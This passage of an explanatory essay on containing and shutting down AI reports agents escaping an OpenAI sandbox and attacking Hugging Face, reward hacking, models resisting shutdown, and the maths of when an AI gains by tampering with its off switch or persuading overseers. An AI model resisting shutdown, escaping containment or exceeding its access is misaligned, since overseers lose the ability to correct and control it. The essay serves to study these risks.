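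Higgins's last point fits Anthropic's tests, where the models had internet access, but not the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had deliberately kept those agents off the internet, and some of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their instructions. A barrier can fail even against a program with no will of its own, so whether containment failed doesn't depend on whether the agents deserve to be called rogue.

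The charge of negligence is mostly right. OpenAI ignored a sighting, left its monitors off and resumed the tests too soon. But these mistakes explain the breakout's length and damage better than its cause. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox beforehand, and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about. Even a careful company can't fix flaws it doesn't know about. Fixing the known flaws didn't contain the agents for long either, since they were back on the internet on the day OpenAI's timeline records the rebuild.

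Other tests support the view that ordinary sandboxes are too weak. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of one from the blog of the security firm Trail of Bits. The tester tried to hold a hacking-oriented version of GPT-5.6 in a standard virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Even harmless-looking features gave the model more to attack, and it escaped so often that the tester concluded no off-the-shelf virtual machine could contain a modern agent with such skills.

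The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026) concludes that AI is getting harder to contain. As AI overtakes people at hacking, very few experts can properly understand a breach. In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the OpenAI escape the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching a catastrophically dangerous level. Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) suggests that it may be the clearest warning people ever get.

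These escapes don't show that a strict sandbox would have failed. The qualification "off-the-shelf" is important, and nobody has reported an agent escaping from a machine built like Guillotine. OpenAI had left its sandboxes partly connected because the agents needed some outside software for their work. Removing that connection would have blocked this escape route, but it would also have made the sandboxes much less useful for training agents.

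The incidents are evidence that people can't reliably contain an AI while using it, at least not without unreasonable sacrifices, but they don't show whether a sufficiently strict box could hold one. OpenAI, a leading AI company with a strong interest in avoiding such publicity, failed to contain models that were far from superintelligent. In July, it said that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Babcock and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that competing projects would be reluctant to adopt burdensome measures, and OpenAI adopted these only after the attack.

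The number of agents probably mattered as much as their skill. If each agent had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one in a batch of 20,000 would succeed was about 86%. That agent could then use a message board to tell the others how to escape. A sandbox that would nearly always hold a single agent may therefore be inadequate for a company that runs thousands of them.

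Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle position between the security specialists and the people who work on AI safety. They write that the safety community has mostly seen the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. The OpenAI case supports parts of both views. Better security would have limited the harm, but the agents would have had no reason to test the sandbox if they had reported that their tasks looked impossible. OpenAI found in a retrospective analysis that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded complex cheating, and that this cheating became more common during the run. The company is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

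### Messages between sandboxes

Green is an outsider to the subject who mostly wants to judge other people's arguments. He criticizes OpenAI's security harshly, but he also has a broader worry. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a place they all used, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He sees in this the two parts of a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. The parts are a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on.

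Personal AI agents could create the same conditions. Each might run in its own sandbox, but its owner wants it to read email, chat messages and shared documents, which other people's agents also read and write. OpenAI's researchers have found evidence that models will pass on such messages. As of late September, Green hadn't seen one spreading outside the laboratory.

This is a stronger challenge to sandboxing than the flaws in OpenAI's software. Engineers can repair a flaw, but if they stop an assistant from reading email, its owner will probably switch to one that can. The agent that posted "GO" changed what the hesitant agent did by writing something it would read, and didn't need to defeat any software. Checking and filtering messages or training agents to ignore such instructions might help, but neither isolates the agents from each other.

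AI companies tightened their containment after the summer, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up. The monitors that would have caught the OpenAI agents read the agents' reasoning, and those agents wrote down nearly everything they were doing. Such monitors would be much less useful against agents that had learned to reason covertly.

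## The off switch, before and after an escape

OpenAI stopped the agents that had broken out in July 2026 by ending their test runs. Many people respond to worries about superintelligence in the same way, saying we can turn off an AI if it misbehaves. Alan Turing mentioned the idea in a 1951 radio talk, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). He imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought people should still feel humbled.

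An off switch works only if the AI is running where its owners can reach it, the AI leaves the switch alone, and somebody decides to press it in time. An AI trying to keep itself running could interfere with any of these conditions.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible AI accepts correction from its makers, including shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements. The AI must tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it develops, so any new AI it builds must be corrigible too.

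A simple program shuts down when someone presses its off button because it can't think about the button. The button is less reliable on an AI that can consider disabling it, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a helper that has no off button.

One approach is to reward the AI for shutting down on command, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose the AI's expected score is 10 points if it keeps running. If shutting down earns 4 points, the AI has an incentive to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 15, it has an incentive to get them to press it, possibly by doing something harmful. Soares and colleagues prove that rewards set too low or too high create these incentives.

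The reward therefore has to match what the AI would otherwise expect, even as its prospects change. A method called utility indifference does this by giving the AI, if someone presses the button, the reward it would have expected if nobody had. The AI then has no reason to give up even a little reward to make a press more or less likely.

But one odd side effect of the method is that it gives the AI a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever it has bad luck. Suppose the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it gets 5 points on average. But it could instead build a small arm that presses its own off button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the AI gets 10, so its compensation for being shut down after tails would also be 10.

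The AI also has no reason to pass the shutdown command on. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't take even slight trouble to make the machines stop when it does. Pressing the button might then stop the AI while the bulldozers keep running.

Soares and colleagues also doubt that adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button would solve the problem, because an AI that gains from misleading people would look for ways to do it that the penalties don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They had no complete solution in 2015, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still describes corrigibility as an open problem.

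### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled an AI that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. When it considers an action, it can act before the person has a chance to stop it, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and let the person either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the AI thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −20, while the person knows which value is correct.

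| What the AI does | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the person decide is best, so the AI has a good reason to keep the switch working. In general, its incentive to do so is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

where U is the value of the action to people, E means the average over what the AI thinks possible, and π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action of value U. In the example, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6.

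If the person always decides correctly, Δ is the smaller of what the AI would lose by switching itself off, here 0.6 × 10 = 6, and what it would lose by acting without permission, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. Neither amount can be negative, and both are positive whenever the AI is not certain whether the action is good or bad. Even if the AI were 99% sure that the action was good, asking would be worth 9.9 and acting immediately 9.7.

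The result depends on the AI treating a press of the switch as information. If the person pressed it at random, the AI could never do better by waiting.

### An AI with a goal of its own

Suppose the AI has a goal of its own, and the action is worth 10 to it whether or not people approve. If p is the chance that they approve, asking is worth 10p, while removing the switch and acting is worth 10. With p at 0.6, the AI gains 4 by removing the switch. Making it less certain about what people want doesn't help, because their wishes matter to it only if they could stop it from acting.

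If the AI would succeed in tampering with the switch with probability s, and people would shut it down after a failed attempt, tampering is worth 10s. The AI then does better to ask as long as s is less than p. An AI that behaves well while it is weak and has a 10% chance of success would tamper once its chance rose to 90%, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

The AI can also try to raise p through useful work, charm or lies. An increase from 0.6 to 0.95 is worth 3.5 to it. The HypnoDrones are the extreme case, where p = 1. Asking is then worth 10, the same as removing the switch, so the AI has no reason to remove it. An engineer who inspected the switch would find that it still works, but nobody would want to press it.

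A good test of shutdown therefore has to cover the people as well as the switch. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes a definition by Carey and Everitt that includes the condition that the AI must make sure people give the shutdown command whenever stopping would be better. An AI that hypnotised its keepers would fail this condition, even if it obeyed every command they gave. The condition is hard to check, though, because people would also leave a good AI running.

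People can also fail to press an off switch without being hypnotized. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when an escalator trapped a man's clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He later died. The danger was visible and anyone was allowed to press the button, which would be much less true of an AI that seemed to be doing its job.

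### Human error and overconfidence

The off-switch game is less reassuring when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

Suppose people make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, asking is worth 6 − 14e, so it is still the best option unless people are wrong more than about 43% of the time. But an AI that is 99% sure of itself gets 9.7 by acting and 9.9 − 10.1e by asking, so it will bypass people who are wrong more than about 2% of the time.

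If the AI's confidence is justified, people are better off when it bypasses them. But if the true chance is still 60% and people are wrong 5% of the time, the overconfident AI takes an action worth −2 when asking would have been worth 5.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for an AI whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

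Here π′ measures how much more likely people are to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that they overrule the AI's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking people who respond to the facts. The second is what the AI would lose if they overruled it at random. The AI should wait for people only if the first term is larger.

As the AI becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and so does the benefit of asking. The protection is therefore weakest for an AI that knows people very well, or thinks it does. Designers can't simply make the AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose its actions badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse when the AI has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between an AI that won't defer and one too inefficient to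 be useful.

In the model, the person's decision is also the AI's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if it concerns the wrong thing. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and want to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game applies only if the AI is unsure whether its programmers gave it the right goal, not just unsure how to achieve it. Developers don't have to build an AI with that kind of uncertainty, and the game doesn't include a method for training one.

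### Theorems about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general theorem about shutdown, which Thorstad discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press less or more likely. The theorem rests on six assumptions, most of them fairly standard. One is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A more controversial one is that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

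Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and to get it pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. It will leave the button alone only if it has no preference, and most agents with goals will have a preference.

Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when Thorstad asks. An AI that cared about people's wishes might do the same, and would take an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing could be disastrous. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build an AI that always does what people want. Thorstad accepts this, but thinks an AI that sometimes fails to do what people want is still very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning and causes a catastrophe.

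This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the theorem to predict disaster. It doesn't help with the AI that has its own goal, because when asked to stop, that AI learns only that p has fallen.

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. They construct new situations in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible, because AI systems apply what they learn to similar cases. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Thorstad also criticises an earlier result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can't predict much about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible goals would favour.

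Other researchers have tried to design agents to which the theorems' conclusions don't apply. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues (2025) treat shutdown as a version of the off-switch problem. Perez summarises their result as showing that no ordinary scale of rewards can express the rule that an AI must never disobey a shutdown command. For example, a penalty of a million points won't deter an AI whose task is worth two million. They solve this by ranking the command above every other goal. But Soares and colleagues had warned that an AI told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might waste vast resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

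Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, train simple agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a small grid world with coins to collect, the trained agents choose more or less at random between a short run and a long one, then collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they have. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, a perfectly neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Thorstad calls this lost performance a "safety tax".

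Losing half the coins would be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe. But a company that accepted a similar loss in performance would be at a disadvantage if its competitors didn't. Success in a grid world is also weak evidence about a superintelligence.

### Whether current agents stop

Researchers have also tested whether real AI agents stop when told to. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

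*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into records of programming work. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the type of task. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any single model, 11.7% on one set of tasks.

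Some agents carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. One model, Kimi K3, tried to postpone a shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". This resembles the instrumental reason for staying on, which is to finish the task, but many of the other agents described the request as suspicious or gave no reason.

Making agents more obedient can also make them obey fake stop requests. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid fake requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Qwen obeyed none, but in similar tests without the check it also ignored 47.5% of genuine requests. If any stranger can stop an AI, its owners will be tempted to make it harder to stop.

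These tests measure whether an agent stops itself. A developer that controls the computers can end the run without the agent's help, as OpenAI did. The agent's cooperation matters more when the developer can't reach every computer the AI is running on.

### After a full escape

After a full escape, the developer can no longer switch the AI off. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do then. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. The paper covers only options that the country could, at least in theory, carry out alone, worldwide and at short notice.

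One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and data centres may have good shielding. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

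Another option is to shut down the internet, which could stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. But the internet has few central points of failure. The US government would have to take control of most of the major network companies, many of them abroad, or of the 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's address system. The second plan would be easier because nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States. However, the AI might not need the address system, which exists mainly so that people can use names instead of numbers. Physically disconnecting everything would be harder still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables.

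A shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and military systems. At best, it would contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

The last option is to fight the AI with other AI. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would spread and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computers wherever it could. But people might have to give the hunter so much independence that they risked losing control of it as well. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

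Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective response, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore essential. Some full escapes might still be stoppable. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer expects to be better options when the authorities can identify the target. If an escaped AI doubled its number of sites every day, it would go from one to about 1,000 in ten days, so the authorities' chances of stopping it would depend heavily on how early they noticed it.

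They would also need to know what they were dealing with. In one exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack and learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

A more hopeful approach is to protect what a hostile AI might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper that is optimistic about using practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. This would help against an AI that nobody could switch off, but the defenders would have to secure a whole country's infrastructure instead of one sandbox.

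### Who can order a shutdown

Two days after OpenAI announced its agents' attack on Hugging Face, two members of the US Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order.

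The bill would help when a company could stop its AI but didn't want to. A fine can't make a company stop an AI that has already escaped its control, although the duty to keep a working switch might make such an escape less likely. In early October, Perez wrote that Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI.

Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other documents on AI governance from several countries and found binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a shutdown, what to preserve or when the system could restart. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a "stop" button or something similar for high-risk systems, but does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

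Perez also used two language models to classify reports of AI-related harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents analysed, nobody stopped the system. Where stopping it would have been possible, the usual obstacle with deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores was that nobody had clear authority to act. With physical systems and agents, the obstacle was more often a lack of technical means. Most of these incidents have little to do with superintelligence, but they suggest that an off switch is of limited use until someone decides who may press it.

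### What a shutdown costs

In June 2026, Anthropic showed that a company can withdraw an advanced model quickly. The US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a way to get around their safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known. It couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

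Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the order came, which gave most users little time to become dependent on it. Anthropic also said other public models had comparable abilities. Withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and power companies had relied on for years would be much harder. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the kill switch bill has already raised concerns about business continuity.

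Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a shutdown would prevent it. If the shutdown costs $1 billion, it is worth ordering once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%. If dependence on the AI raises the cost of a shutdown to $50 billion, the chance must exceed 50%. Good evidence about an AI's intentions is hard to get, so officials might not become that confident until it was too late.

Dependence therefore raises p in the off-switch game, as persuasion does. An AI with its own goal could raise p deliberately by making itself indispensable. But it may not need to, because its owners can make money by putting it in charge of as much as possible.

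A sudden stop can also be dangerous. Perez compares AI with chemical plants, where operators have to shut equipment down in the right order, and railways, where stopping one train affects others. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI should do if it is told to shut down while controlling heavy machinery on a building site. Stopping immediately could endanger people nearby, but an AI that needs several days to finish safely would keep running in the meantime.

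Owners can make a shutdown less disruptive by maintaining backup systems that don't need the AI, which Perez recommends, and by practising shutdowns. A hospital that goes back to its old system for a day every month knows whether it can manage without the AI. But it has to keep paying for the old system and for staff who can use it, and a competitor that does neither will have lower costs until it needs to shut its AI down.

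## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and its critics

The kill switch bill assumes that companies will keep building stronger AI systems and that somebody will be able to stop one that turns dangerous. In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that nobody could stop a superintelligence. The book is the fullest recent statement of the claim that people can't contain one, although much of its argument is about why they would need to.

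The book reached the New York Times best-seller list within three weeks. Reviewers disagreed sharply. Tom Whipple, the science editor of The Times, found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, wrote in The Times Literary Supplement that things were worrying, but not nearly as worrying as the book suggests.

### The argument

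The case has roughly four premises.

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so they can't choose a system's aims directly.
2. A superintelligence grown in this way would almost certainly have aims that differ from ours.
3. It would find ways to pursue those aims that its makers had not foreseen and could not block.
4. Nobody could undo the first failure, because the people who might learn from it would be dead or powerless.

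If all four are true, anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods kills everyone.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), written independently of the book, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on the first of the four premises, which is the least controversial. Hinton said that researchers designed the learning algorithm, which is a bit like designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm produces networks that are good at doing things, but nobody really understands how they do them. If a model threatens a journalist, its developers can't find and delete a faulty line of code. They have to train the model further or put filters around it and see whether that helps.

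MIRI distinguishes two alignment problems. Outer alignment means picking a goal that would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could. Inner alignment means getting a chosen goal into the AI at all. Stories about wishes that go wrong are about outer alignment, but MIRI thinks developers are a long way from facing that problem because they don't yet know how to give an AI the goal they choose.

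The main analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is natural selection, which shaped humans to pass on their genes. Humans evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which served that purpose well until people invented junk food. Training might similarly give an AI goals that match its developers' wishes in the lab but stop matching them once the AI has new options.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had criticised an older version of this argument in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but it would be silly to predict that engineers will build one that way. If the process that produces AI favours benign aims strongly enough, it doesn't matter that most possible aims are harmful. This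 is a good answer to anyone who simply counts the possible goals, but a weaker one to the junk food example, because natural selection didn't choose at random either and still produced creatures with aims of their own.

An AI with different aims would be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, which MIRI illustrates with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish changes its plan when an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. MIRI argues that any AI able to finish long, difficult projects would need the same persistence, and that developers are training for it because it is useful.

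The third premise applies Yudkowsky's older idea of cognitive uncontainability to the whole world. Someone who plays Stockfish can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

The book illustrates this with a long story about an AI called Sable. Sable escapes its developer's control unnoticed, gains money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic that leaves society more dependent on AI. It later becomes a superintelligence and uses up the Earth's resources, and humanity dies out. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possibility, not a forecast. Sable succeeds because they wrote the story that way, as Lantz did with the HypnoDrones, but their story requires only a full escape that people fail to notice, rather than a device that takes over every mind at once. OpenAI's slow reaction to its agents' breakout in 2026 makes such an escape easier to believe.

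### Before and after

Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the fourth premise as a gap between two periods. In the earlier period, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the later one, it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the earlier period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the later one.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He might behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so you would learn little about what he would do with an army.

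Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it had a chance to take over, but this would only test an AI that was not smart enough to see through the deception, and the weapons it was offered would be fake. They could also try to read the AI's internal processing and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a prediction depends on a theory of how minds change as they become superintelligent, and nobody could have tested that theory either.

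*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to a space probe that flew towards Mars for 330 days and lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers couldn't reach the probe to fix the valve, but they could use this finding to build a better probe, whereas after a failure with a superintelligence there might be nobody left to try again.

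A space probe is easier to get right than a superintelligence in one way, because it doesn't try to defeat its engineers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that space engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but attribute this to a solid understanding of the machine, which they say AI researchers lack.

Adam Becker, reviewing the book in The Atlantic, wrote that the authors "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims". On the book's website, they answer such complaints with another story. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for delivering a package to another star at close to the speed of light, and will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's laws, which pass almost every test anyone can think of. The only warnings are a few small anomalies, such as an error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. A delivery planned with Newton's laws would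 still fail, because they don't work at that speed.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a danger is unreal until someone has tested it, but it also weakens some of the evidence for the book's position. If we can infer little about an AI's behaviour after the gap from its behaviour before it, then bad behaviour by present systems is also limited evidence that a superintelligence would be hostile. This uncertainty is a good reason not to build a superintelligence, but it gives much weaker support for being sure that everyone would die.

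Clara Collier's review is harder to dismiss as an outsider's reaction because it appeared in Asterisk Magazine, a journal close to the effective altruism movement. Collier found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing, with premises that aren't fully explained, and called both men "persistently unable to update their priors". That charge has some basis, since the central worry is much older than the language models it now covers. The argument could still be right, but its defenders should say what they would have expected to see by now if it were wrong.

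### Both safeguards have to fail

The first two premises are about alignment and the third is about containment. The fourth, that neither gets a second try, applies to both. The conclusion follows only if alignment and containment both fail, because a superintelligence with good aims could be uncontained without killing anyone, and one with terrible aims would be harmless if it couldn't affect anything.

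If *a* is the chance that alignment fails, and *c* is the chance that containment fails given that alignment has failed, the chance of catastrophe is *a* × *c*.

| Alignment fails | Containment then fails | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That estimate requires both kinds of failure to be more than 90% likely, and even higher if there is a chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. Someone who gives containment an even chance of working can't agree with MIRI's estimate, but a 48% chance of extinction would still not be a reason to go ahead.

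So Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence depends on containment being nearly hopeless. They give two arguments for that view in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, also on the website.

One argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that developers won't try to contain a powerful AI. Fifteen years ago, sceptics said that nobody would be stupid enough to give one much freedom. Companies now connect their systems to the internet, let them run code and give them people's emails, because this makes the systems more profitable. A company that kept its AI tightly restricted would lose to a more reckless competitor.

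*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that containment wouldn't work even if developers tried it. A computer buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe but useless. Suppose instead that its keepers let the AI talk to one person, Alice, in the hope of getting miraculous new technology. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't understand, since no human could have invented the technology alone. The AI can then act in the world through her, even if it doesn't trick her into opening the box.

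The argument about Alice is right for the case it describes, but many designs are possible between a concrete block and a machine whose instructions Alice follows blindly. Examples include a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks one answer from a list that people have already checked, and an AI that only finds proofs. The authors could reasonably reply that nobody is spending billions of dollars to build a machine that ranks a list of drugs. That reply reduces the second argument to the first, which is a claim about what companies want rather than what is possible.

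The first argument has held up well, and the escapes of 2026 support it. But it is a prediction about people, and laws or public pressure could make it false. The book calls for a far larger change in what companies do.

### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the whole picture is mistaken. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly, through the decisions of people and institutions. They call "AI is normal technology" a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. They expect people to stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling it.

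Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to arguments like the book's is that "intelligence" conflates capability and power, which they propose separating in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. Roughly, capability is what a system can do, and power is how much it can change the world around it. A brilliant adviser without money, staff or authority is capable but not powerful. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they use this distinction to reject the idea that AI development has a critical point, dividing Before from After, beyond which control becomes infeasible.

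Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many limits on an AI's power, such as regulation, liability and the need for someone's permission, are external, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Similarly, in *Universal Paperclips*, the AI can't add a processor until its supervisors let it.

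In the thought experiment, the supervisors let the AI act. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on an AI's power "are (and should be)" external, and they describe their view as being as much a prescription as a prediction, so the prediction may fail if people don't follow the prescription. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI gets much of its power from the people who deploy it, and expect those people to hand over that power for money. On this point, the two sides disagree less about computers than about whether institutions will withhold power from an AI when granting it is profitable.

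Narayanan and Kapoor support their view with a survey in which most American doctors used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Malpractice law and professional rules gave the doctors good reasons to be careful. But the survey is from 2024, and AI companies don't have anything like the medical profession's rules.

The guide also says that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit this view well, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during the company's own tests, so no hospital or bank had to adopt them first. But the harm was limited and outside defenders stopped the attack, which fits the rest of the theory better.

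They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 trial, in which AI beat expert persuaders, doesn't quite refute this, because people sacrifice little by changing an opinion or giving away part of a £1 bonus. But anyone who assumed that AI could do little better than the best human persuaders should now be less confident.

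In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. A government following their advice should therefore watch for self-improvement.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have started to do so themselves. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announces a research organisation, STABL, that will measure progress towards it. In their first results, frontier agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests regularly.

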